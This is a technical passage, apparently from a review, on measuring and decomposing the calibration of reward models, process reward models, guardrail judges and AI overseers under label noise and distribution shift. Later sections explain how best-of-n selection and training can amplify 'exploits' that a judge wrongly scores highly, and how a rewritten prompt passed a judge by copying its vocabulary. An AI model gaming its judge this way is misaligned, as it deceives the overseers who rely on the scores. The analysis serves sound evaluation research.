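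This offset does no harm if a developer uses the scores only to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. It matters if the developer keeps every answer that scores above 4, since the second model would let through all the legal answers and none of the cooking ones. It also matters if someone tracks the average reward from month to month while the mix of questions changes. To detect the offset, an evaluator needs outcomes for individual answers, such as whether an expert would accept each one.

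### Reward variance

Two reward models that rank the same answers correctly can still train a language model at different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and *reward variance* as how much the reward varies among the answers a language model tends to give to one prompt. The paper proves that when this variance is low, training is slow no matter how accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve a language model more slowly than a less accurate one with higher variance. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this.

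The reason is visible in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which a language model has one adjustable number for each possible answer. Training changes the number for answer y in proportion to

π(y) × (R(y) − R̄)

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and R̄ is its average reward on that prompt. If all the likely answers have almost the same reward, every change is small.

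Two hypothetical reward models rank three answers identically. A weak language model gives the best answer 2% of the time and each of the others 49% of the time, while a strong one gives the worst answer 2% of the time and each of the others 49%.

| Reward model | Best answer | Middling answer | Poor answer | Variance, weak model | Variance, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.020 |
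| H | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.204 |

Both reward models have perfect accuracy and the same range. Training with G quickly stops the weak model from giving poor answers, but G scores the strong model's two usual answers almost equally. H separates those two answers clearly but is slow to move the weak model away from poor ones. Razin and colleagues likewise showed that a reward model can work well for one language model and produce low reward variance for another, so testing reward models alone cannot show which one a developer should use.

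Reward variance is related to Yates's terms but can't be read directly from them. Larger gaps between rewards produce preference probabilities further from 0.5. For small gaps and β = 1, the probability is roughly 0.5 plus a quarter of the gap, so the variance of the reported probabilities is about an eighth of the reward variance. Part of that variance comes from the slope, and the rest is scatter. If the larger gaps mostly favour the answers that raters prefer, the slope rises too.

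But reward variance involves no outcomes at all. Adding random numbers to the rewards raises it just as real differences in quality do, and then the extra variance in the reports is almost all scatter. Reward variance also depends on the answers of the model in training, whereas slope and scatter come from the pairs in the test set. And multiplying every reward by 10 raises reward variance a hundredfold without changing resolution. (Some training methods divide rewards by their standard deviation on each prompt, which removes differences of scale but also magnifies noise when the real differences are small.)

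### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Developers often treat its score as the probability that a language model will reach the right answer if it continues from that step. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation on mathematics problems. They had the language model finish each partial solution eight times and compared the score with the share of completions that reached the right answer.

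They call the average squared gap a Brier score, but their outcome is a success rate rather than 0 or 1. This changes what the number contains. The ordinary Brier score is the sum of miscalibration, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Measuring against the true chance of success q removes the irreducible loss:

average of (r − q)² = miscalibration + grouping loss

Process reward models are one of the few cases in which an evaluator can get close to the true chance of success, q, by running the same case repeatedly. With eight runs, sampling error in the estimate of q adds q(1 − q)/8 to the average squared difference between the score and the estimate. For a partial solution with an even chance of success, that is 0.031, even if the score is perfect.

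Park and colleagues also report a *positive Brier score*, which counts only overestimates:

average of max(r − q, 0)²

For one widely used process reward model, overestimates made up between 71% and 92% of the squared error on a standard set of problems, depending on which language model was finishing the solutions. Underestimates made up the rest. On harder competition problems, the share from overestimates was at least 96%. The ordinary miscalibration term would not show this, because it squares the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies and so loses their direction.

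Overestimates don't affect a developer who only picks the highest-scoring solution, because any correction that keeps the order of the scores leaves the same solution on top. They do affect a developer who uses the scores to decide how many attempts to pay for. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, a developer needs seven attempts if each has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and 44 if each has a 0.1 chance. If the score is 0.5 but the true chance is 0.1, the developer stops after seven attempts and has only a 52% chance of a correct solution.

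Something like this happened with Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest language model in the study. It solved 47.6% of the standard problems when the reward model picked the best of 64 attempts. When the raw scores set the number of attempts, it made about one per problem and solved 22.8%. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model to give a cautious estimate that the true chance of success should exceed about 90% of the time. When those estimates set the number of attempts, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 41 per problem and solved 46.2%.

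Fine-tuning also reduced the squared error more than three standard recalibration methods did. Those methods treat all cases with the same score alike, so they cannot reduce grouping loss. A fine-tuned reward model can use the question and the position of the step to give those cases different scores. The larger reduction suggests that some of the original error was grouping loss, although Park and colleagues did not measure it separately.

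Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, trace part of the overestimation to the training data. Write q₁ for the chance of success of the model that produced the training examples, and q₂ for that of the model now in use. The error of a score r is then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The gap q₁ − q₂ is positive when the current model is the weaker one, so even a reward model that learned its training data perfectly will overestimate.

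Their method trains 20 scoring heads on one model, gives more weight to the heads that best fit held-out data, and then shifts weight towards the lower scores. Averaged over four benchmarks that mix images and text, it compares with a standard process reward model as follows. (The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.)

| Method | Squared error | From overestimates | From underestimates |
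|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.2090 | 0.1945 | 0.0145 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 0.1731 | 0.1476 | 0.0255 |

Overestimates fell by 0.047 and underestimates rose by 0.011. The trade was worthwhile here, as accuracy when picking the best of 16 solutions rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. But the positive Brier score alone would have overstated the improvement, because it doesn't count underestimates. It isn't a proper score, since a model that always reports 0 gets a perfect result. Evaluators should therefore report it only alongside the full squared error.

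### Two judges with the same components

Suppose two overseers each check the same 1,000 outputs and report the probability that each one is acceptable. Of these outputs, 800 are acceptable and 200 are bad.

| Judge | Report | Outputs | Acceptable | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.9 | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| J | 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| K | 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| K | 0.6 | 500 | 300 | 200 |

Both judges have a Brier score of 0.12 and are perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.04, a slope of 0.25, scatter of 0.03 and no bias. A company might release every output whose reported probability reaches a fixed threshold and block the rest.

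| Threshold | Bad outputs released, J | Good outputs blocked, J | Bad outputs released, K | Good outputs blocked, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 300 |

J misses 80 bad outputs at a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.7, while K misses all of them at 0.5 and none at 0.7. The company can't see this from any term in Murphy's or Yates's decomposition, because the terms average over all the reports and the company acts only on which side of the threshold each report falls. AUC doesn't help either. It is higher for K (0.81) than for J (0.75), even though K blocks nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

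A company that has settled on a threshold should therefore measure the share of bad outputs each judge misses at that threshold. A company that can still choose its threshold should look at the full distribution of reports, since moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 makes K a very safe judge but also blocks 300 good outputs.

### A guarantee for the total

Guardrail models are overseers that label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) turn those labels into probabilities by taking the probability the model gives each label and rescaling the two to add up to 1. They then ask how high the model's Brier score could be on future cases from the same source.

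The guarantee combines the score on the labelled examples with a penalty for the complexity of the fine-tuning. A judge with millions of adjusted numbers could have memorised its examples, but an adjustment of a few bits is too small to store them. The penalty depends on the adjustment's length in bits divided by the number of examples. For one 8-billion-parameter model, sharing one scaling factor across all layers cut the smallest adjustment from 576 bits to 80.

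With adjustments this small, Lamb and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for five guardrail models, even from 792 examples. On the largest dataset, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most 17–23%, depending on the model. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing, although its error rate on test cases was two to seven percentage points lower.

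Lamb and colleagues set out Murphy's decomposition and say that a guarantee on the Brier score covers calibration as well as accuracy. It does so only weakly. If the Brier score is at most U, then miscalibration is also at most U, and resolution is at least the outcome variance minus U. With U = 0.12 and a base rate of 50%, resolution must be at least 0.13, but miscalibration could be anywhere from 0 to 0.12, and judges J and K would both satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also stops holding if a developer changes the model under supervision, its instructions or the mix of prompts.

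### Seven ratings from one model

An AI system can also oversee its own answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 in seven ways. One rating was confidence. The other six, which come from a psychological theory of how people appraise situations, were effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals.

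They rescaled the ratings into probabilities of being correct, with high effort as a low probability, and calculated Murphy's terms. Averaged across the models, effort had the lowest miscalibration and the highest resolution. Confidence had reasonable resolution but much higher miscalibration, because models were usually too optimistic. Pleasantness had fairly low miscalibration only because its ratings stayed close to the average, much like those of a forecaster who always reports the base rate.

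The resolution result is easier to trust than the miscalibration result. Converting the ratings into probabilities differently would change the miscalibration, but the same answers would still share a rating, so the resolution would stay the same.

Although all seven ratings come from the same model and concern the same answer, the effort ratings have higher resolution and contain information about correctness that the confidence ratings lack. The model may have lost that information by giving nearly every answer a high confidence rating, or it may use different cues to answer the two questions. An evaluator who compared one model's confidence ratings with another's effort ratings could easily mistake the effect of asking different questions for a difference between the models.

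Better ratings also don't guarantee better decisions. In a further experiment, models could decline to answer after reflecting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 28.2% of hard questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35.2% after reflecting on its confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings helped predict its mistakes, but it still answered most of the questions it would get wrong.

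### Learning from a miscalibrated AI

Human overseers increasingly see an AI system's probabilities while they work. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment on what people learn from them. The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells with feedback, then saw an AI system's prediction after each of another 100 judgements, and finally judged new cells alone. Their chance of winning a $4 bonus was 1 minus their Brier score in the last phase, so honest reports gave them the best chance of winning.

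Three groups saw predictions from the same network, which was right about 94% of the time, but each group saw them in a different form. One saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy and had a miscalibration of 0.036. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which had a miscalibration of 0.005 and were mostly close to 0 or 1. The last saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

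All three groups began with a miscalibration between 0.062 and 0.067. It fell to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other two, so the only display that improved people's calibration was itself badly calibrated. The researchers' explanation is that participants were far too extreme to begin with, and only the cautious display gave them a milder example to follow.

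Chance inflates these figures, because each person's miscalibration is estimated from only about 100 judgements in five bins. The inflation is about 0.010 in the first phase and 0.008 in the last, which had 120 judgements. It can't explain a drop of 0.02, and it affects all three groups alike.

Resolution rose by 0.010 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, but this gain was not clearly larger than in the other groups. The share of correct classifications rose by three or four percentage points in every group. So people could have learned to give milder reports in general, or learned which cells deserve more doubt. To separate the two, the researchers recalibrated everyone's reports from before and after and compared their spread. Recalibration undoes a general change in caution, so any remaining gain must come from sorting the cells better. That gain was slight and about the same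 in all three groups.

The cautious display therefore changed how people turned a judgement into a number, but probably not what they saw in the cells. This agrees with the older training experiment that Yates described, in which feedback improved calibration but not resolution. The display experiment is also better evidence than a comparison of two finished systems, because the researchers assigned the displays at random and measured the same people before and after. But it tested a single task for about an hour, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

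### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far treat every outcome as correct, but for reward models and overseers, the outcome is often a judgement by a person or another model.

Suppose a rater records the wrong outcome in a fraction e of cases, at random and equally often in both directions. A group with a true event frequency of f then has a recorded frequency of

e + (1 − 2e)f

With an error rate of 10%, a true frequency of 0.7 becomes 0.66 and a true frequency of 0.3 becomes 0.34. All frequencies move towards 50%, while the system's reports stay where they were. Here is what this does to Systems A and B, which both had a Brier score of 0.21 on correct labels:

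| System | Labels | Miscalibration | Resolution | Slope | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0 | 0.040 | 0.16 | 0.034 | 0.210 |
| A | 10% wrong | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.036 | 0.226 |
| B | Correct | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.28 | 0.080 | 0.210 |
| B | 10% wrong | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 0.087 | 0.238 |

Resolution is multiplied by (1 − 2e)², here 0.64. When the base rate is 50%, slope is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Scatter grows, because the reports vary as much as before but the recorded outcomes explain less of that variation. Although System A is perfectly calibrated, it now looks slightly overconfident.

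The wrong labels also break the tie. B loses more than A because its reports are more extreme, and an extreme report receives a heavy penalty whenever the label is wrong. An evaluator would conclude that A is better, although the two systems are equal on the true outcomes. A developer who recalibrated either system on these labels would make it too cautious.

Rater errors also change the measured bias when the base rate isn't 50%. For overseers J and K, the true base rate is 80%, but a rater with the same error rate would record 74%. Both overseers would then seem to rate outputs 0.06 too highly, even though they are unbiased.

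An evaluator who knows the error rate can easily reverse these effects. Dividing A's measured resolution of 0.0256 by 0.64 recovers the original 0.04. One way to estimate the rate is to have two raters label the same cases. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases. Taking the majority of three such raters cuts the error rate to 2.8%, and resolution then shrinks by only 11%.

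The blood-cell experiment went further and used the unanimous classification of three specialists as ground truth. Unanimous labels are rarely wrong, but requiring them excludes the cells that experts disagree about, where a second opinion would help most.

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, as when 60% of people prefer one joke to another. If the outcome is what a randomly chosen rater will prefer, 0.6 is the correct report, and the variation among raters is part of the irreducible loss. The variation is label noise only if one answer really is better, as with two solutions to an equation. Evaluators need to decide whether they are measuring what raters prefer or which answer is better before they correct for disagreement.

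Errors that the rater shares with the system make the system look better than it is, whereas random errors make it look worse. Suppose a reward model always gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer it prefers. That answer is really better in 70% of pairs, but raters prefer it in 80%, because in 10% of pairs the raters and the model both prefer a worse answer because it is longer.

| Outcome | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
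|---|---|---|---|
| What raters preferred | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Which answer was better | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

More raters would not reveal this if they all have the same weakness.

The answer key may also come from a stronger AI system. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, took 4,961 prompts that people had given to chatbots and had a cheap model judge score five systems' answers. They then recalibrated the judge's scores against a small sample of GPT-5's verdicts. The 95% intervals for a system's average quality missed GPT-5's average in all 50 repetitions before recalibration and contained it about 95% of the time afterwards.

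The correction failed for one system, which was deliberately unhelpful. Its recalibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. Landesberg and Narayan could detect this bias only because they had GPT-5's verdicts on that system's own answers. The same check would miss errors in answers that fooled both the cheap judge and GPT-5. Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar errors, which suggests that some answers will fool both.

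## Which components survive which kind of shift

The components describe a system on the cases used to measure them. On new cases, some components will stay the same and others will change, depending on how the new cases differ from the old ones.

### Three kinds of shift

A case consists of an input, meaning everything the system receives, and an outcome. New cases can differ from old ones in three ways:

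- Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of the event given the input stays the same. A clinic starts seeing older patients, but the risk at each age is what it was.
- Under *label shift*, the base rate changes, but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. During an epidemic more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.
- The relation itself can change, so that the same input goes with a different chance of the event. A new treatment saves patients who look exactly like those who used to die.

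*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls label shift "prior probability shift" and a change in the relation "concept drift".

The same change can be a different kind of shift for systems with different inputs. If a clinic starts seeing more smokers, a system that has smoking status as an input faces covariate shift. For a system whose only input is the patient's age, the relation between input and outcome has changed, because the risk at each age has risen.

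### Two factorisations

A system's record is a table of how often each report occurs with each outcome. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, factorised such a table in two ways. With r for the report and o for the outcome, they are

p(r, o) = p(o | r) × p(r)

p(r, o) = p(r | o) × p(o)

The top line multiplies the chance of each outcome given the report by how often the system gives that report. The bottom line multiplies the chance of each report given the outcome by how often that outcome occurs.

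*Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) lists which measures belong to which distribution. The calibration curve, which plots event frequency against report, comes from p(o | r). Yates's slope, which is the difference between the mean reports for events and non-events, comes from p(r | o). So do AUC and the two variances that make up scatter, which are the variance of the reports among events and the variance among non-events.

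Label shift does not change the distribution of inputs within each outcome, so an unchanged system's reports keep the same distribution within each outcome, p(r | o). The slope and AUC depend only on p(r | o), so they also stay the same.

Covariate shift leaves the chance of the event given the input unchanged, but it can change p(o | r), and with it the calibration curve, because a system may give the same report for many different inputs. Calibration therefore needs an extra condition that slope does not.

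### When events become rare

Suppose label shift lowers the base rate from 50% to 10% for System A, which reports only 0.7 or 0.3. Of 1,000 new cases, 100 are events, and A reports 0.7 for 70 of them and for 270 of the 900 non-events. The event therefore happens in 70 of the 340 cases where A reports 0.7 (21%) and in 30 of the 660 where it reports 0.3 (5%).

| Component | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
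|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Outcome variance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.126 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| Bias | 0 | +0.336 |
| Slope | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Scatter | 0.0336 | 0.0336 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Always reporting 0.1 would now score 0.09, so A has gone from useful to much worse than a constant forecast. Someone who tracked only A's Brier score would not notice the change.

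The Brier score stays at 0.21 only because A's mean squared error happens to be the same for events and non-events. In general, if these errors are L₁ and L₀,

Brier score = b × L₁ + (1 − b) × L₀

Label shift changes the weights on L₁ and L₀ but not their values. This can break a tie between two systems, even when all their components match. Overseers J and K from the previous section had identical Murphy and Yates terms when 20% of the outputs were bad, but J's mean squared error is 0.045 on acceptable outputs and 0.42 on bad ones, while K's is 0.06 and 0.36.

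| Share of bad outputs | Brier score, J | Brier score, K |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.064 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 50% | 0.233 | 0.210 |

J is better when bad outputs are rare, and K is better when they are common. J and K both had a scatter of 0.03, but at 50% bad outputs it is 0.041 for J and 0.019 for K. Scatter is the average of the variances for the two outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, so it stays the same under label shift only if those variances are equal, as they are for System A.

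A user who knows the new base rate can repair the probabilities without any new outcomes. By Bayes' rule, if the base rate goes from b to b′,

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

The odds multiplier is 1/9, which turns A's 0.7 into 0.21 and its 0.3 into 0.05, the correct values. A's score improves to 0.084. System B, whose forecasts are too extreme, must first be recalibrated on the old cases. Otherwise its 0.9 would become 0.5, although the event now happens in only 31% of the cases where it forecasts 0.9.

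Yates's terms can also help estimate the new base rate, b′. The mean report on the new cases equals m₀ + slope × b′, where m₀ is the mean report for non-events. System A has an m₀ of 0.42, a slope of 0.16 and a mean report of 0.436 on the new cases, so b′ is (0.436 − 0.42)/0.16, or 0.1. The estimate is imprecise when the slope is small. With 1,000 new cases, A's estimate would have a 95% margin of about seven percentage points either way. It would also be wrong if the shift were not a pure label shift.

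*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) examined US forecasts of whether a coming month or season would be in the coldest, middle or warmest third of the range for 1961–90, along with similar forecasts for rain and snow. The forecasters' average probabilities stayed near one-third, but 1995–98 was warmer and wetter than the reference period. Skill scores were very low, but the temperature forecasts had substantial resolution, because warm outcomes were more common when forecasters gave them higher probabilities. Wilks did not test whether this was a pure label shift, but a label shift would produce this combination of poor calibration and useful resolution.

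### When the mix of cases changes

Now suppose System B, which reports 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, is given only the kinds of case that it rates at 0.7 or 0.3, in equal numbers. We assume for now that all cases with the same report have the same true chance of the event, so it still happens in 60% of the cases rated 0.7 and 40% of those rated 0.3.

| Component | All cases | Only 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
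| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Miscalibration | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Slope | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Scatter | 0.080 | 0.038 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 |

B treats every case as it did before, but the clear cases that it used to separate easily are gone. It now does no better than always forecasting 50%, and it seems to have lost its ability to separate events from non-events. Scatter has halved for the same reason, which an evaluator could mistake for an improvement in consistency.

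Miscalibration stays at 0.01 only because all of B's reports are off by the same 0.1. When the size of the error varies, the average can change with the mix of cases even if the calibration curve stays fixed. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) simulated a model that was correct only at an input of zero and too extreme everywhere else. At an input of 0.1 it reported 62% when the true chance was 52%, and at 0.5 it reported 92% when the true chance was 62%. As the inputs were moved back and forth, a standard measure of calibration error rose and fell, although neither the model nor the true relation had changed. An evaluator comparing a system's calibration on two sets of cases should therefore look at the curves as well as the averages.

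If the relation between reports and outcomes changes, any component can change. Suppose the event starts to happen in 40% of the cases where System A reports 0.7 and in 60% of those where it reports 0.3. A's Brier score is now 0.33 and its slope is −0.08. The base rate is still 50% and A gives each report as often as before, so detecting the change requires new outcomes matched to the reports.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

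An evaluator rarely knows in advance which kind of shift to expect, but van Amsterdam (2025) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the direction of cause and effect can help. The argument builds on a principle that Schölkopf and colleagues also use: the process that turns a cause into its effect usually doesn't depend on how common the cause is. When a model moves to a new setting, the cause may therefore become more or less common while the process stays the same.

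In *prognosis*, a model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A change in the patients is then a covariate shift, so calibration should stay the same and AUC should change. In *diagnosis*, a model infers a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain. A change in the patients is then a label shift, so AUC should stay the same and calibration should change. If a third factor causes both the inputs and the outcome, both calibration and AUC may change. In van Amsterdam's example, smoking can cause both yellow fingers and lung cancer.

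Van Amsterdam simulated both tasks in three settings. In the diagnostic task, disease affected 20% of patients in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in a hospital. The average test result was 0 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones. A result of 0.5 is equally likely in both groups, so the chance of disease at that result equals the setting's base rate. A model trained in one setting therefore gives wrong probabilities in another, but ranks patients just as well.

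In the prognostic task, the settings had different distributions of risk. A model that knew each patient's true risk would have had a slope of 0.043 in screening, 0.063 in general practice and 0.032 in the hospital, and it would have been perfectly calibrated in all three. (The paper describes the hospital as having the highest prevalence. In the prognostic task, though, its average risk was one-third, the same as in general practice, and only the spread was smaller.)

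There is much less evidence from real models. Van Amsterdam took 1,170 validation studies of 342 heart-disease models from a published review and measured how far AUC had moved from its original value, relative to its distance from 0.5. These changes varied 8.2 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 15.1. This is the predicted direction, but only 16 of the studies tested diagnostic models, and they covered 11 models. The variance could also differ for other reasons, such as smaller samples in the prognostic studies. The review had no usable calibration data, so the prediction about calibration remains untested. Van Amsterdam also notes that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence in reviews of diagnostic tests, which would not happen under a pure label shift.

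If the theory is right, unchanged AUC and calibration on supposedly new cases may mean only that those cases resemble the old ones. Van Amsterdam considers a change in only one of them better evidence of robustness.

### Calibrated on average is not enough

Van Amsterdam defines calibration in the usual way, as an average over all cases with the same report. The proof that calibration survives covariate shift makes the stronger assumption that the report matches the true chance for every input. It also assumes that every kind of new input occurred among the old cases.

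The mixed system shows why the stronger assumption matters. When it reports 0.7, the true chance is 0.9 in half the cases and 0.5 in the rest, and when it reports 0.3, the true chance is 0.5 in half and 0.1 in the rest. Now suppose it is given only the harder half of its cases, where the true chance is always 0.5.

| Cases | Brier score | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
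| All | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Harder half | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |

The grouping loss has become miscalibration. The mixed system was already wrong by 0.2 on every case, but errors in opposite directions used to cancel out among cases given the same report, and now they don't. Its Brier score rises by 0.08 because the new cases are less predictable, and the score of a forecaster who knew every true chance would have risen by the same amount. The mixed system now scores worse than a system that always reports 50%, which would score 0.25.

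The uniform system reports the true chance for every input, so changing the mix of its inputs cannot make it miscalibrated. The two systems had the same component profile, so Murphy's and Yates's terms cannot reveal this difference in advance, but an estimate of grouping loss might.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a system is perfectly calibrated exactly when it sorts its inputs into groups and reports the event frequency in each group. There can be one group for each distinct input or a single group for all of them. A forecaster who always gives the base rate uses a single group, and loses calibration as soon as the base rate changes.

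Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, produced the same failure in a trained neural network. They recalibrated it on simulated data, so that the event occurred in 70–80% of cases where the network reported a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. After a covariate shift, the event occurred in nearly all cases in that range.

An evaluator who can see the new inputs but not their outcomes can sometimes correct this. Pampari and Ermon weight each old case by how much more common its input has become, then recalibrate on the weighted cases. Suppose conflicting clues rise from half of the mixed system's cases to three-quarters. The old cases with conflicting clues get a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 0.5. The weighted event frequency behind a report of 0.7 is then

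(1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.6

which is correct for the new mix. Gupta and colleagues prove that a version of this method works with enough data, if the weights are known and bounded. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the weights, which requires noticing that the second clue exists and has changed.

### Which direction forecasting and judging run

Forecasting resembles prognosis in that the evidence comes before the outcome, but the evidence need not cause the outcome. A poll comes before an election without deciding it, and both reflect what voters think. Other questions are closer to diagnosis. By the time an agency publishes the growth rate for a quarter, that growth has already affected the sales and tax figures that a forecaster reads. An AI forecaster that searches the news will usually find a mix of causes, effects and mere correlates of the outcome, so the causal argument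 gives little reason to expect either its calibration or its AUC to hold.

The causal direction depends on what the overseer judges. A proof's validity depends only on its text, so a new mix of proofs is a covariate shift. Judging from a program whether its author meant to cause harm is a diagnosis, because the intention came first and shaped the program.

How evaluators collect the cases matters too. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) gives the example of two question-answering datasets whose tasks look the same but whose causal directions are opposite. SQuAD annotators wrote questions about passages they were given, so the answer came before the question. For Natural Questions, annotators found answers to people's existing search queries, so the question came first.

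Tests for overseers often resemble SQuAD in this respect. Suppose an evaluator plants bugs in half of a set of programs, and an overseer that is calibrated on this set reports a 90% chance that a program has a bug. If only 1% of programs in real use have bugs, and those bugs are like the planted ones, then by Bayes' rule the same report should mean a chance of about 8%. At a fixed threshold, the overseer would miss the same share of bugs as in the test, but most of its alarms could be false.

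*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's objective can affect both the prompt and the choice of the better answer. This can confound reward models, even though they seem to run in the causal direction because a rater reads two answers and then chooses. In one widely used dataset, raters apply one standard to answers when the prompt comes from someone seeking help and another when the prompt tests for harmful answers. A reward model trained on such data may learn to tie each standard to its type of prompt, and then fail when someone applies the other standard to the same type.

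### Picking the best answer and training against the score

Developers often use a judge's scores in ways that change the mix of answers. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n independent answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In training, the developer adjusts the model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Although they affect calibration differently, both methods cause covariate shifts, because whether a particular answer is correct does not depend on how the developer obtained it.

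Suppose a judge reports the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt is correct. It gives a fifth of the answers 0.9 and the rest 0.4. Of the answers that score 0.9, 90% are correct and 10% are *exploits*, wrong answers that the judge scores highly. Of the answers that score 0.4, 40% are correct.

| Method | Answers scoring 0.9 | Mean score | Correct when the score is 0.9 | Correct overall |
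|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20% | 0.50 | 90% | 50% |
| Best of 4 | 59% | 0.70 | 90% | 70% |
| Best of 16 | 97% | 0.89 | 90% | 89% |
| Training that favours exploits | 100% | 0.90 | 20% | 20% |

Selection depends only on the score, so among answers that score 0.9, for example, it returns correct answers and exploits in the same proportions as the model writes them. The calibration curve for this prompt therefore doesn't change, even though the judge has grouping loss.

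In the last row, training has made exploits 80% of the answers. The score doesn't prevent this, because a correct answer and an exploit earn the same reward. But developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the ideal solution would then multiply each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Correct answers and exploits with the same score would keep their old proportions, as in selection. Real training adjusts parameters that many answers share, so it may favour whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to learn.

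*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a related difference between best-of-n and training in how much each can amplify an exploit. Best-of-n returns only answers that the original model wrote, and it can make no answer more than n times as likely. An exploit that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts will appear at most 16 times in 10,000 with best-of-16, whereas training could make it the usual answer. Rewriting a model's instructions to raise a score can also break the link between score and quality. In a production system that Wahi describes, a new prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

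Selecting the highest-scoring answer can still increase miscalibration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger n in best-of-n sampling makes it easier to find answers that exploit a reward model's errors. Suppose 1% of a model's answers score 0.99 and are always wrong. When the model answers once, they add about 0.01 to miscalibration. With best-of-100, one of them is returned 63% of the time, and they add 0.62. The calibration curve is equally wrong at 0.99 in both cases, but selection puts far more answers there.

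The guarantee for selection also applies to each prompt separately. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 80% of answers score 0.9, and 95% of those are correct. On hard prompts, 10% of answers score 0.9, and half of those are correct. With one answer per prompt, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are correct. With best-of-16, nearly every easy prompt and 81% of hard prompts produce at least one answer that scores 0.9. Only 75% of the selected answers with that score are correct, because more of them come from hard prompts. The answers must also be independent. If the model revises each answer after seeing the score of the last one, it can learn what the judge scores highly within a single prompt.

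Razin and colleagues add that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but not always for training. They also warn that accuracy measured on other models' answers can mislead, because training applies the reward model to the answers of the model being trained. An evaluator can predict the effect of best-of-n selection by labeling a large sample of the original model's answers to each prompt and simulating the choice. Measuring the effect of training requires new labels for the trained model's answers.

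## Evidence from systems tested on new cases

The theory predicts which components should change under each kind of shift. Experiments are needed to show whether components measured on familiar cases predict performance on unfamiliar ones. Most of the evidence concerns one component, calibration, and much of it comes from image classifiers.

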